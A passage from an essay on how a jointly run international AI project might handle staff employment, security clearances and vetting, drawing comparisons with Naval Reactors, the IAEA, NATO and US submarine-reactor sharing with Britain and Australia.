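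### A joint international project

If several governments built AI together, they would also have to agree on who employed the experts and who granted their security clearances. Each country could lend its own engineers, who would keep their jobs and clearances at home. That would be quick, but an engineer whose next promotion depended on his ministry might hesitate to criticize a laboratory in his own country. The project could instead employ the experts directly, set its own pay and keep them for long terms, which would be closer to how Naval Reactors works.

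A joint project between countries would still depend on their governments for security clearances. NATO, for example, relies on each member to vet its own citizens. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs its own nuclear inspectors, but a country can reject individual inspectors. A host country with the same right could keep out the most skeptical reviewers. The members could limit this by agreeing beforehand on a common vetting standard and a short list of reasons for rejecting someone. They would also have to vet the contractors' employees. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving American AI developers wider access to government vetting, but a joint project would need every member to trust the result.

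Naval Reactors offers little guidance on how rival countries could share an AI project. The United States has shared submarine reactor technology with Britain since 1958 and more recently agreed to share it with Australia, but both are close allies, and neither has ever shared control of the American office. An AI project that included rivals would probably have to restrict what each one could see. Reviewers from every country might test a finished model in a secure building, while only people the host had cleared could read the training code. The other governments could then check many of the host's claims, but they would have to rely on the host to tell them what they had not been shown.
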